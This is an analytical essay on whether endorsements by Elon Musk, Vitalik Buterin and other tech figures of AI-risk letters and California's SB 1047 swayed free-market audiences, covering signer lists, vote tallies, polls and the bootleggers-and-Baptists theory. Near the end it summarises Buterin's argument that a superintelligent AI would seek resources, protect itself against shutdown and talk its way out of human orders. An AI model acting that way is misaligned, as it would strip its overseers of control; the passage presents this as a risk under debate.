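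The signers also asked for new AI regulators, tracking of powerful models and large pools of computing power, a certification system, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. A libertarian would find these demands much harder to accept than SB 1047, which would have let developers keep training larger models if they took precautions. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation, so a signature doesn't prove that someone feared mass death.

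Musk did sign this letter. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune when the list had just over 1,100 names, highlighted him, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also signed. The list later grew to 31,810 names.

Of these four, only Musk clearly passes the test for a tech-libertarian messenger. He had quarrelled with regulators for years, and he was now asking governments to step in if companies would not stop. He was also the most famous of the "unelected tech leaders" who, the letter said, should not make such decisions. Wozniak is a celebrated engineer but not particularly opposed to regulation. Mostaque ran an AI company. Tallinn had co-founded the institute that published the letter, so his signature would not have surprised anyone who knew that.

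Musk may not have meant much by signing the pause letter. In June 2023 he said he hadn't thought anyone would actually agree to the pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. Someone who expects a proposal to fail can sign it without thinking hard about whether he would want to live under it.

The letter may also have made later warnings less persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in the rationalist community, thought it badly flawed and refused to sign, but he was glad at the time that it existed. He took that back in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing that opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He gives no data, but he followed these arguments closely and had no reason to exaggerate his own side's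 failure.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers did not ask for a pause, a law or a regulator. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he signed this statement, which had no technical detail either.

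Musk did not sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). Fortune (2023) noted on the day of its release that neither he nor Wozniak was on the list, and that nobody from Meta was either. Musk's name is also missing from the long list of signers archived the next day. It is easy to assume he did sign, because the prominent names on the center's site now include two co-founders of his company xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

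Of the first 50 signers on the archived list, 28 gave a university or research academy as their affiliation. Another 19 worked for companies that develop AI, including one who also had a university post. The remaining three were current or former public officials. None of the 50 was famous for arguing for free markets.

Technology founders appear further down, including Tallinn, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, Dustin Moskovitz of the software company Asana and Simon Last of the note-taking company Notion. They are Silicon Valley figures, but not necessarily libertarians. The signer nearest to a libertarian in the strict sense was probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had already called for a worldwide moratorium. He had been warning about AI for about two decades, so readers who knew that would have learned nothing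 new from his signature.

The research group Rethink Priorities polled American adults about the sentence within days of its release, and a majority agreed with it. The poll doesn't show whether the signers changed anyone's mind.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute released a new, short statement on 22 October 2025. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported it the same day. The signers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and controllably.

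The 2025 statement called for a prohibition, which the extinction statement had not. But it was less restrictive than the pause letter in one respect, because developers could keep building AI that fell short of superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who signed both statements, pointed out that the loudest critics of the 2025 statement did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly have affected anyone in that time.

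The institute had clearly looked for signers outside AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative commentators, beside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Signers from business included Wozniak and Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin. DIGIT, a technology news site, also lists Tallinn and Peter Jensen, whom it credits with inventing the first mobile app. Musk is not among the signers named in any of these accounts, although his signature would have been newsworthy.

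Beck is the most interesting name for a free-market audience because he has argued for small government on the radio for many years, but his listeners have no special reason to think he understands AI. Bannon is a populist who distrusts large technology companies, so his signature is not surprising. Neither man is a tech-libertarian. The institute had found conservatives willing to sign, but its best-known signers included no prominent technologist with a record of defending free markets.

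Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* reports a poll released with the launch. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the last figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95% includes everyone who was undecided or wanted only mild rules. The institute was also campaigning for the position that its poll found most Americans held.

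The three lists include many scientists, a good number of AI executives, some founders and very few libertarians. Musk signed only the pause letter. When campaigners cite the letters as proof that Silicon Valley's free-marketeers are worried about AI, they are mostly citing people whom free-marketeers had never considered their own.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Free-market readers could explain the executives' signatures with the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which Yandle published in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. *Bootleggers and Baptists* recounts how he joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised that many regulators already knew the economics he had expected to teach them, and more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules. Some companies were afraid that he and his colleagues would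 get rid of the rules. Yandle concluded that firms often want a rule because it protects them from competition or new technology.

Yandle's example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes legal bars and shops and sends them the customers. Regulators also like the ban because it is easy to administer. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers can profit without speaking up. By 1999, economists and legal scholars had applied the idea to matters as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Yandle described the original theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

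Someone who accepts the theory can treat a businessman's support for a rule as evidence against the rule. Companies normally resist regulation that costs them money, so when one asks for it, the reader looks for the hidden gain. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposed AI rule would mainly protect large companies from competitors. He expects the head of a large AI company to endorse such a rule with probability 0.6, and to endorse a rule without that benefit with probability 0.1. If the executive does endorse it, the reader's suspicion becomes:

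(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

His suspicion of the rule has risen from 30% to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an executive's endorsement can leave a campaign worse off than no endorsement. The same reader might become slightly more worried about AI but much more hostile to the bill.

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems and withdraw licences from developers who broke safety standards. Microsoft also supported licensing. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle himself applied the theory to Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. He thought Altman might well be sincere, but also saw him as a potential bootlegger, because a company already ahead could help write the standards for everyone else.

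The charge is much stronger against Altman's testimony than against the extinction statement. Licensing can keep new companies out of a market, and economists have many examples of this. The statement contained no rule, so nobody could profit from it directly. It could still have helped Altman by frightening politicians into accepting licensing, which is presumably why Yandle treated the two together.

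### Marc Andreessen's version

Andreessen (2023) made the best-known use of the theory against AI warnings in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the extinction statement. He defined the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He warned that the bootleggers usually win. He argued that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks turned the resulting law to their advantage and grew even larger.

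Andreessen also stretched Yandle's theory, in which Baptists and bootleggers are different people with different reasons. He suggested that many apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to warn about AI. On this view, an executive who warns about AI is protecting his market share, a researcher is protecting his salary, and anyone who gets nothing out of it is naive, so it is hard to think of anyone whose warning would count. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links about people paid to attack AI and found a group at Stanford who already had jobs there and had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

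Andreessen's essay attacks motives, but he wrote that this wasn't enough and that his opponents' arguments also deserved an answer on the merits. He argued that AI is mathematics and computer code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals and did not evolve to compete for survival, so imagining that it might decide to kill anyone was a category error. He also called the fear unscientific, because he thought the people who held it could not name a test that would prove them wrong or say how anyone would know that danger was near.

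Andreessen's demand for a test was fair, and the pause letter did not meet it, since it named no result that would show a model was too dangerous to train. His claim about goals is weaker. A chess program doesn't want anything in the human sense, but it still beats people who try to stop it winning. Someone can fear a system that pursues a badly chosen objective without thinking it is alive. Andreessen soon went back to motives, writing that some AI builders were exaggerating the danger to advertise the importance of their own work and comparing the wider movement to an apocalyptic cult.

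Andreessen answered the argument and also dismissed the people making it, and the dismissal spread further. A month later, a Fortune headline described him as attacking the big companies that want regulation as "bootleggers", in Confino (2023), *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*. That word fits in a headline more easily than an argument about whether software can have goals. His firm, a16z, later used the same theory against advocacy groups, arguing that idealists and opportunists work side by side in these groups, which benefits established companies.

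### Did the signers stand to gain?

Musk's case suits the critics best. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reports that a Nevada business filing lists him as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March 2023. That was 13 days before the date on the pause letter. The filing became public only in April, so people who read his name on the letter in March did not know he was starting a competitor to OpenAI. Fortune reported that by the time he presented xAI in July, he was said to have bought thousands of processors for it.

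The pause would have helped a newcomer like Musk catch up. It would have stopped work only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to hold off on better models for six months, a long time in this industry, while a new company hired staff, bought chips and trained models up to the same level. Andreessen's bootleggers, by contrast, already lead the market and want rules that keep others out.

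Several people concluded that Elon Musk had a commercial interest in a pause. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told Fortune that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signs a call for a pause while speeding up his own project. Hoffman had an interest too, having co-founded the rival company Inflection AI. Pirate Wires, a technology publication sympathetic to free markets, reported Musk's signature and then immediately quoted his complaint that OpenAI had become a profit-maximising company under Microsoft's control, but did not explicitly connect the two.

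The question came up again in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was only an open, non-binding letter with hundreds of other signers, according to a copy of The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The coverage says he signed shortly before xAI was founded, but the Nevada filing shows that the company already existed. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyers wanted an expert to testify about extinction, the judge found it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field.

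Some evidence also favors Musk. In August 2017, more than five years before he launched xAI, he wrote that AI posed vastly more risk than North Korea, in a post that Fortune reprinted at the launch. He can't have invented the worry to help xAI. But he wasn't disinterested in 2017 either, because he was co-chair of OpenAI. OpenAI says he demanded majority ownership and full control of a planned for-profit company that autumn, but it published that account while fighting him in court, so it deserves some caution.

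Musk later said he had never expected a pause. If that was true, he can hardly have signed in the hope of gaining six months to catch up. But he said it after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to sound relaxed about it, and he gave up nothing by signing a letter he expected to have no effect. He most likely had both a sincere, long-standing fear of AI and a commercial reason to want OpenAI slowed down. A free-market reader was entitled to discount his signature heavily. His support for SB 1047 in 2024 is harder to discount, because by then he had a working AI company that the bill could have covered.

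The charge is implausible for most other signers. A philosopher or climate scientist who signed the extinction statement had no AI company to protect. Professors do have other motives, such as grants, attention or the comfort of worrying about a remote danger instead of one they helped cause. But nearly everyone who speaks in public has such motives, and they are much weaker than a stake in a company worth billions.

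The letters gave campaigners almost no signers who were both trusted by libertarians and free of any stake in AI, the combination for which the theory of unexpected messengers predicts a large effect. The signers with the least to gain were mostly professors, whom free-market readers did not regard as allies. The businessmen might have had more credibility with those readers, but they often had money or a position in AI. D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board, for example, and Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic.

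A signer can also profit from a warning that is correct. The bootlegger's income has no bearing on whether alcohol ruins families. Yandle's theory can't show whether AI is dangerous, but it gives a reason to examine a rule closely, especially for provisions that burden small firms more than large ones.

The objection from self-interest applies to both sides. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) observed that early investors like him stand to gain most from the technology he promotes. A reader who dismisses Altman's warning because of his interest in a licensing system must also dismiss Andreessen's reassurance because of his interest in unregulated growth, and would still have to judge their arguments.

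### An argument about the proposal itself

Dean Ball called the 2025 superintelligence statement counterproductive and silly, but in Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, he objected to the proposal rather than the signers' finances. Ball thought the signers had avoided the main difficulty, that a ban would have to cover the whole world or somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. He also feared the global body that would have to enforce the ban. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this view and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

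The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first show that many of them oppose something and work out a policy later. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not wait for exact definitions of "child" and "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. He was especially worried by the condition that scientists must first agree superintelligence is safe, because he couldn't see how the research needed to reach that agreement would stay legal. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised, because he thought the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

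Mowshowitz thought Ball was offering a false choice between a global authority with unchecked power and building superintelligence as soon as possible. But he took Ball seriously as an opponent, and Ball offered to debate Tegmark live. The argument may have been better partly because the best-known signers included no head of a leading AI company, so opponents had no obvious person to accuse of seeking rules that would benefit their own business. Ball's preference for arguing about how a policy would work in practice may have mattered as much. The signatures did not persuade Ball, because he objected to how a ban would be enforced, and a more surprising list of signers would not have answered that.

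## Elon Musk's endorsement of California's SB 1047 in 2024

On 26 August 2024, five days before California's legislative session ended, Musk wrote on X that the state "should probably pass" SB 1047. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people. He said he had argued for more than 20 years that AI should be regulated like any other product that might endanger the public. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

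Musk risked more with this post than with his signature on the pause letter, because he was now backing a specific bill with penalties. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, pointed out that the bill would probably affect him personally, since xAI had just opened a new supercomputer in Memphis. He also had no obvious wish to please California's Democrats. In July he had announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. KQED reported that he called a law on gender identity in schools, which Newsom had just signed, the "final straw". Wiener, whose bill Musk would endorse six weeks later, replied that Musk had benefited from the state's subsidies.

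### Supporters and opponents of the bill

Unlike Musk, most of the technology industry's big names opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the start-up funder Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it. Several well-known Democrats also opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

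| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Investors and funders | Groups that Jaan Tallinn funds | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks | Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng |
| Politicians | Scott Wiener and most of the legislature | Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, London Breed |
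| Unions | SAG-AFTRA (screen actors) | |

In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that he meant well but argued that the bill would miss its goals, hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Transformer reported that Li, a Stanford professor, wrote an influential op-ed against the bill without disclosing that her start-up had raised $100 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz.

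Many opponents also said that the bill was a plot by the big AI companies to capture their regulators. This charge became less plausible once OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. Critics could still say that Anthropic and xAI were the companies seeking to benefit from regulation, but both were smaller than the firms they would supposedly have shut out.

### The hope that Musk would answer the "nanny-state" charge

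The bill appeared to come from the left. All four of its legislative authors were Democrats, and one of its three sponsors was a progressive non-profit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten after the veto that Musk was the endorser who had excited him most. Opponents in Silicon Valley had presented the bill as an attempt by nanny-state Democrats to crush progress. Alexander wrote that Musk had "impeccable credentials for being pro-progress and anti-nanny-state-Democrats", which made him "the perfect person to puncture this objection". Alexander was explaining why he had been hopeful, and he never claimed that Musk had succeeded.

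Opponents had already dismissed the bill's other supporters as part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation and has spent heavily on AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had looked at a list of organisations backing the bill and remarked, "EA just doing EA things." Campaigners hoped Musk's support would be harder to dismiss this way, since opponents could not plausibly call him a typical effective altruist.

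Musk did have a connection to the campaign. Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser and also headed a group whose political arm sponsored the bill. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's decision to speak up, but his only evidence was that the two men got along. If the guess is right, a free-market reader should discount the endorsement somewhat, because support that the campaign gained through Musk's own adviser is less impressive than support from someone who had studied the bill alone. It wouldn't make Musk insincere, since people often form sincere opinions with the help of advisers they trust.

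Critics had accused Hendrycks of self-interest because he held a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company that might have gained business from the bill. He then gave up the stake, and he says he also turned down about $20 million of shares in xAI. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away that sum, then corrected himself in a footnote. Few people in the dispute did as much to remove a financial motive, but it doesn't seem to have won over his accusers.

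### Why Musk supported the bill

Musk may have acted from long-held conviction. He had publicly called AI a greater risk than North Korea in 2017, before he founded xAI, and he endorsed SB 1047 even though it contained no exemption for xAI.

His claim to have advocated regulation for over 20 years is harder to check. It would mean he started in 2004 or earlier, more than a decade before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* repeated the claim without comment. The exact number matters little, because even seven years is enough to show he held the view long before xAI existed.

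If Musk really feared a catastrophe, he might have used his money to do more than write a two-sentence post. The post was his only known contribution, while the bill's opponents were paying lobbyists. His use of "probably" also suggests that he had doubts. But a lukewarm endorsement can still be sincere, and he would have had little reason to call the decision difficult if he had been trying to promote his products.

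Musk's critics attributed his endorsement to his rivalry with OpenAI. He had fallen out with Altman and sued the company twice. But if he wanted to hurt OpenAI, he should have favoured rules that burdened it more than xAI, as the 2023 pause would have done. SB 1047 would have applied the same thresholds to both companies, and it would not have stopped anyone from training a larger model. OpenAI might have crossed the thresholds sooner, but it had also had much longer to build the safety teams needed to comply.

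More plausibly, Musk supported the bill to look more responsible than Altman, a subtler form of rivalry. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill the week before, although Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023. Musk had almost nothing to lose by supporting it, and the contrast with Altman could help him even if the bill never became law. The timing fits this explanation, but he would have had to speak that week anyway, because the legislature had to vote by 31 August.

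Critics of AI regulation also argue that rich companies can bear its costs more easily than start-ups, but companies' positions on SB 1047 were almost the opposite of what this theory predicts. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk, who owned the newcomer xAI, supported it. On this theory, the biggest developers had the most reason to support the bill because compliance would add proportionally less to their costs. If, for example, tests, paperwork and audits cost every covered developer $5 million, they would add 5% to the price of a $100 million training run but only 0.5% to a $1 billion run.

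Another difficulty with the theory is that most start-ups fell below the bill's cost thresholds and would have paid nothing. They could still have suffered indirectly, because many build on models that companies like Meta let them download, and LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill would essentially kill open-source AI. If Meta had stopped releasing its models, those start-ups might have become paying customers of companies like xAI. That is a possible but roundabout way for Musk to make money, and the bill's duty to shut a model down did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

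Musk's conviction therefore best explains why he endorsed the bill, and his quarrel with Altman may have made the decision easier. A sceptical reader had good reason to discount the endorsement, but not as heavily as his signature on the pause letter.

### The votes before and after 26 August

Nobody has shown that Musk changed any votes. The totals in the bill history from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* run counter to the idea that he won support for the bill.

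| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senate appropriations committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate | 30 | 9 |

In the Senate, opposition grew from one vote in May to nine in August. Economic Security California Action (2024), the bill's progressive sponsor, called the May vote broadly bipartisan. But seven of the 40 senators did not vote that day, according to LegiScan's *Votes*, and abstaining lets a legislator avoid taking sides.

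In the Senate committee on 16 May, Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) recorded five Democrats in favour and no vote from the two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto. Both voted no on 29 August. In the Assembly committee on 18 June, eight Democrats voted yes and three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. All three voted no on 28 August. Two Democrats on these committees, Josh Becker and Jacqui Irwin, switched from yes to no. None of the five Republicans moved towards the bill after Musk endorsed it, although they belonged to the party most likely to listen to him.

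The votes don't show that Musk put them off. Opponents had campaigned all summer, and Li's op-ed, the letter from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's announcement all came between the earlier and later votes. A member who was absent in June may already have been firmly opposed. The bill was also amended twice in the week before Musk's post, with some of the changes made to satisfy Anthropic.

Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, did vote yes in the Assembly. Neither sat on the June committee, so there is no earlier vote there to compare for signs that they changed their minds. Even if Musk persuaded both, he didn't affect the result, because 46 Democrats voted yes and the bill needed only 41 votes. News reports that evening gave the count as 41 to 9, presumably because some members had not yet recorded their votes.

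This points to a flaw in the campaigners' strategy. They valued Musk for his standing with people who distrust the government, but Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature and the governor's office, and they didn't need a libertarian to assure them that the bill was compatible with capitalism. Newsom did worry about innovation, and a respected entrepreneur might have reassured him, but Musk had spent the summer attacking him and was supporting Donald Trump for president. Conway, a billionaire investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall in 2021, apparently lobbied against the bill and was surely better placed to influence him.

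When the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office released *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, which quoted Hinton, mentioned an op-ed by Bengio and cited public polling. It did not mention Musk, who had endorsed the bill three days earlier. Wiener's staff may have doubted that Musk's name would help with Newsom, or thought that scientists would be more convincing.

### The polls

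Alexander reports that Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. This is probably a fair measure of opinion, because people from both sides agreed on a neutral wording for the poll after opponents released an earlier one with a loaded question. Support was strong across groups including Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

Without a comparison group or an earlier poll, the poll can't show how much of the support for the bill was due to Musk. Alexander doesn't give the poll's dates, so it might have come before Musk's post. Support was already high before the post. By 29 August, three days after it, Wiener's office had written that polls had "repeatedly" found overwhelming support in both parties, and pollsters could hardly have carried out several surveys in that time.

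The 62% came from a poll of Californians, while the nearly 80% in YouGov's September poll came from voters across the country. Differences between those populations, or in the wording of the question, could easily account for the 18-point gap, so it isn't good evidence that Musk's endorsement raised support.

Polls taken the week before and the week after Musk's post would probably have missed an effect on libertarians unless it was large. If each poll had surveyed 500 Californians and opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference of up to 6 points in 95% of such pairs. If one person in ten was a libertarian, each poll would include only about 50 of them, and chance could produce differences of up to 19 points among them.

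### How investors and free-market writers responded

Conservative news outlets reported the endorsement neutrally. Fox Business printed Musk's whole post and explained the bill's main provisions without suggesting that he stood to gain. It described him as the owner of X and did not mention xAI, so readers who relied on it had no particular reason to suspect a commercial motive. The Washington Times (2024) opened its report with Musk's view that the government must regulate AI. These were good conditions for an unexpected messenger to persuade readers, since they got the surprising message from a friendly outlet. However, no one appears to have measured whether readers changed their minds.

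On X, where people knew about xAI, the reaction was more hostile. One critic asked why a man who thought AI might destroy humanity had started a company to build it. Others, including the promoter of rapid AI development who posts as Beff Jezos, suggested that Musk was trying to hurt his enemies. The question about xAI was reasonable, but it concerned Musk's consistency more than the bill.

Musk's endorsement does not appear to have changed the mind of any prominent opponent of the bill. Alexander wrote that he didn't think any of them had changed position, or even stopped calling the bill a plot by big AI companies after three of those companies had opposed it. He was a disappointed supporter of the bill, but the investors' behaviour supports his account. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill until the veto. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the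 AI regulation*, described Casado, a partner at the firm, as one of the most forceful opponents in a "winning crusade". By December Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead in debates on regulation, but he expressed no regret about the outcome.

Mike Knoop, a software founder, came closer to changing sides. He had opposed the bill because he thought progress towards human-level AI had stalled and didn't want anything to slow it further. He then decided the final version would do practically nothing and might reassure people who would otherwise demand something worse. He would still have opposed it if he had expected it to have any effect. He was judging the text of the bill, and Musk had no obvious influence on him.

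Reason and the Cato Institute do not appear to have reconsidered the bill after Musk's post either. For writers at such organizations, his support was one fact among many. A Hollywood actors' union also supported the bill, and its letter to Newsom focused on AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. A reader who suspected that the bill's supporters disliked technology could easily have given the union's letter more weight than Musk's two-sentence post.

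Share prices also suggest that investors did not expect the bill to hurt large technology companies badly. Alexander noted that on the first trading day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about 0.5%, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so if investors had expected it to reduce these companies' value by 3%, the veto should have lifted their shares by about 1% relative to the market. A smaller expected loss could have gone unnoticed in a normal day's trading, however, and none of the four companies was a start-up of the kind that venture capitalists said they were defending.

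The clearest change of mind in Alexander's account came from the left. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, had thought that most talk of AI's power was hype, but he grew alarmed after using the products. Jacobin, also a socialist magazine, published a sympathetic article, although its writer was already an effective altruist. Alexander suspected that socialists had become friendlier because people worried about AI had finally shown that they would fight big technology companies, which would mean that the opponents of SB 1047 did more to win over the left than Musk did to win over the right.

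After the veto, Dean Ball, one of the bill's leading free-market critics, described the AI safety movement as broadly optimistic about technology and sceptical of massive state intervention, a view that did not depend on Musk's endorsement. He feared that the movement would now ally itself with unions and campaigners against misinformation, and he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers or transparency. Alexander replied that SB 1047 was already the compromise, and that Ball should first find some opponents who would accept a weaker bill.

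## Vitalik Buterin, who praised SB 1047 and later distanced himself from AI safety campaigns

Vitalik Buterin also praised SB 1047, but unlike Musk, whose critics could point to xAI, he doesn't sell AI models. His wealth comes from cryptocurrency. He created Ethereum at 19, and Fortune (2023) noted that his influence had spread well beyond the cryptocurrency industry. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no bank, company or government controls it. People who build on it and invest in it tend to value decentralisation, and many distrust regulators.

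Buterin shares most of that outlook. He has called his programme a kind of techno-libertarianism that accepts some government intervention now to prevent a worse loss of freedom later. He also thinks AI could kill everyone. He should have been better placed than anyone to reach a free-market audience without being suspected of a business motive.

### Defensive acceleration

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for more enthusiasm about technology and the markets that produce it. Buterin answered at the end of November with a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed with much of the manifesto, and thought that even a decade's delay to technology in general would do enormous harm and that American drug regulators were far too cautious. But he denied that companies pursuing profit would automatically develop the right technologies. He pointed out that the ozone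 layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it.

Andreessen's allies include the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who want to speed up nearly all technology. Buterin proposed d/acc instead, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and that work without a central authority. He thinks defence and decentralisation support each other, as in Switzerland, where the mountains made invasion hard and so let the Swiss govern themselves without a strong ruler to protect them.

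Buterin wants open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and cheap tests to protect people from pandemics. For wars and disasters, he wants infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected. He also wants more secure computers, and cryptography that lets people prove their citizenship without revealing their identity. He favours prediction markets and Community Notes to help people judge what is true. Community Notes is a feature of X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve the corrections.

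Buterin considers AI different from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that might surpass ours. Almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and humans use resources and might try to switch it off. He called this argument speculative, but thought it worth some worry because it had survived more than a decade of criticism. He also did not think human orders would restrain such a machine for long. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could probably persuade the child, given enough time to talk, to sign a paper freeing them.

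Buterin rejected the two usual remedies. The first is to let a single trusted body build superintelligence. He feared that AI surveillance would let a few hundred people, or even a board of five, control an entire country, and he had just watched OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman without properly explaining why. The second is to have many competing AIs so that none can dominate. In his experience with Ethereum, developers had needed deliberate effort to cut one program's share of the network from above 70% to under 45%, and he thought a self-improving AI might pull too far ahead for anyone to respond.

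Buterin preferred AI tools that keep a person involved at each step, followed by brain-computer interfaces and eventually some merging of humans and machines. This plan is the weakest part of the essay because it works only if the interfaces arrive before superintelligence.

In nine polls across three social media platforms, Buterin also asked his followers whether they would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it for everyone by ten years. The group was a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal" when he summarised the essay in his newsletter (Clark, 2023, *Import AI 351*).

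The polls are useful because the respondents were largely Buterin's own audience, but they don't show that this audience wanted a delay. Most libertarians would presumably have chosen competition with neither a monopoly nor a delay, but the polls didn't offer that option. The results do suggest that campaigners would lose this audience by proposing a licensing scheme that leaves AI to a few approved firms. Buterin wondered whether banning the most advanced research and requiring everything else to be open source might be more popular.

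### How the two camps read the essay

Before publishing the essay, Buterin took comments from people who disagree about almost everything to do with AI, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jaan Tallinn, and Sriram Krishnan, who later criticised the superintelligence statement while at the White House. This seems to have helped the essay's reception. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that is very concerned about AI, said the essay had won praise both from people who want to speed AI up and from people who fear it.

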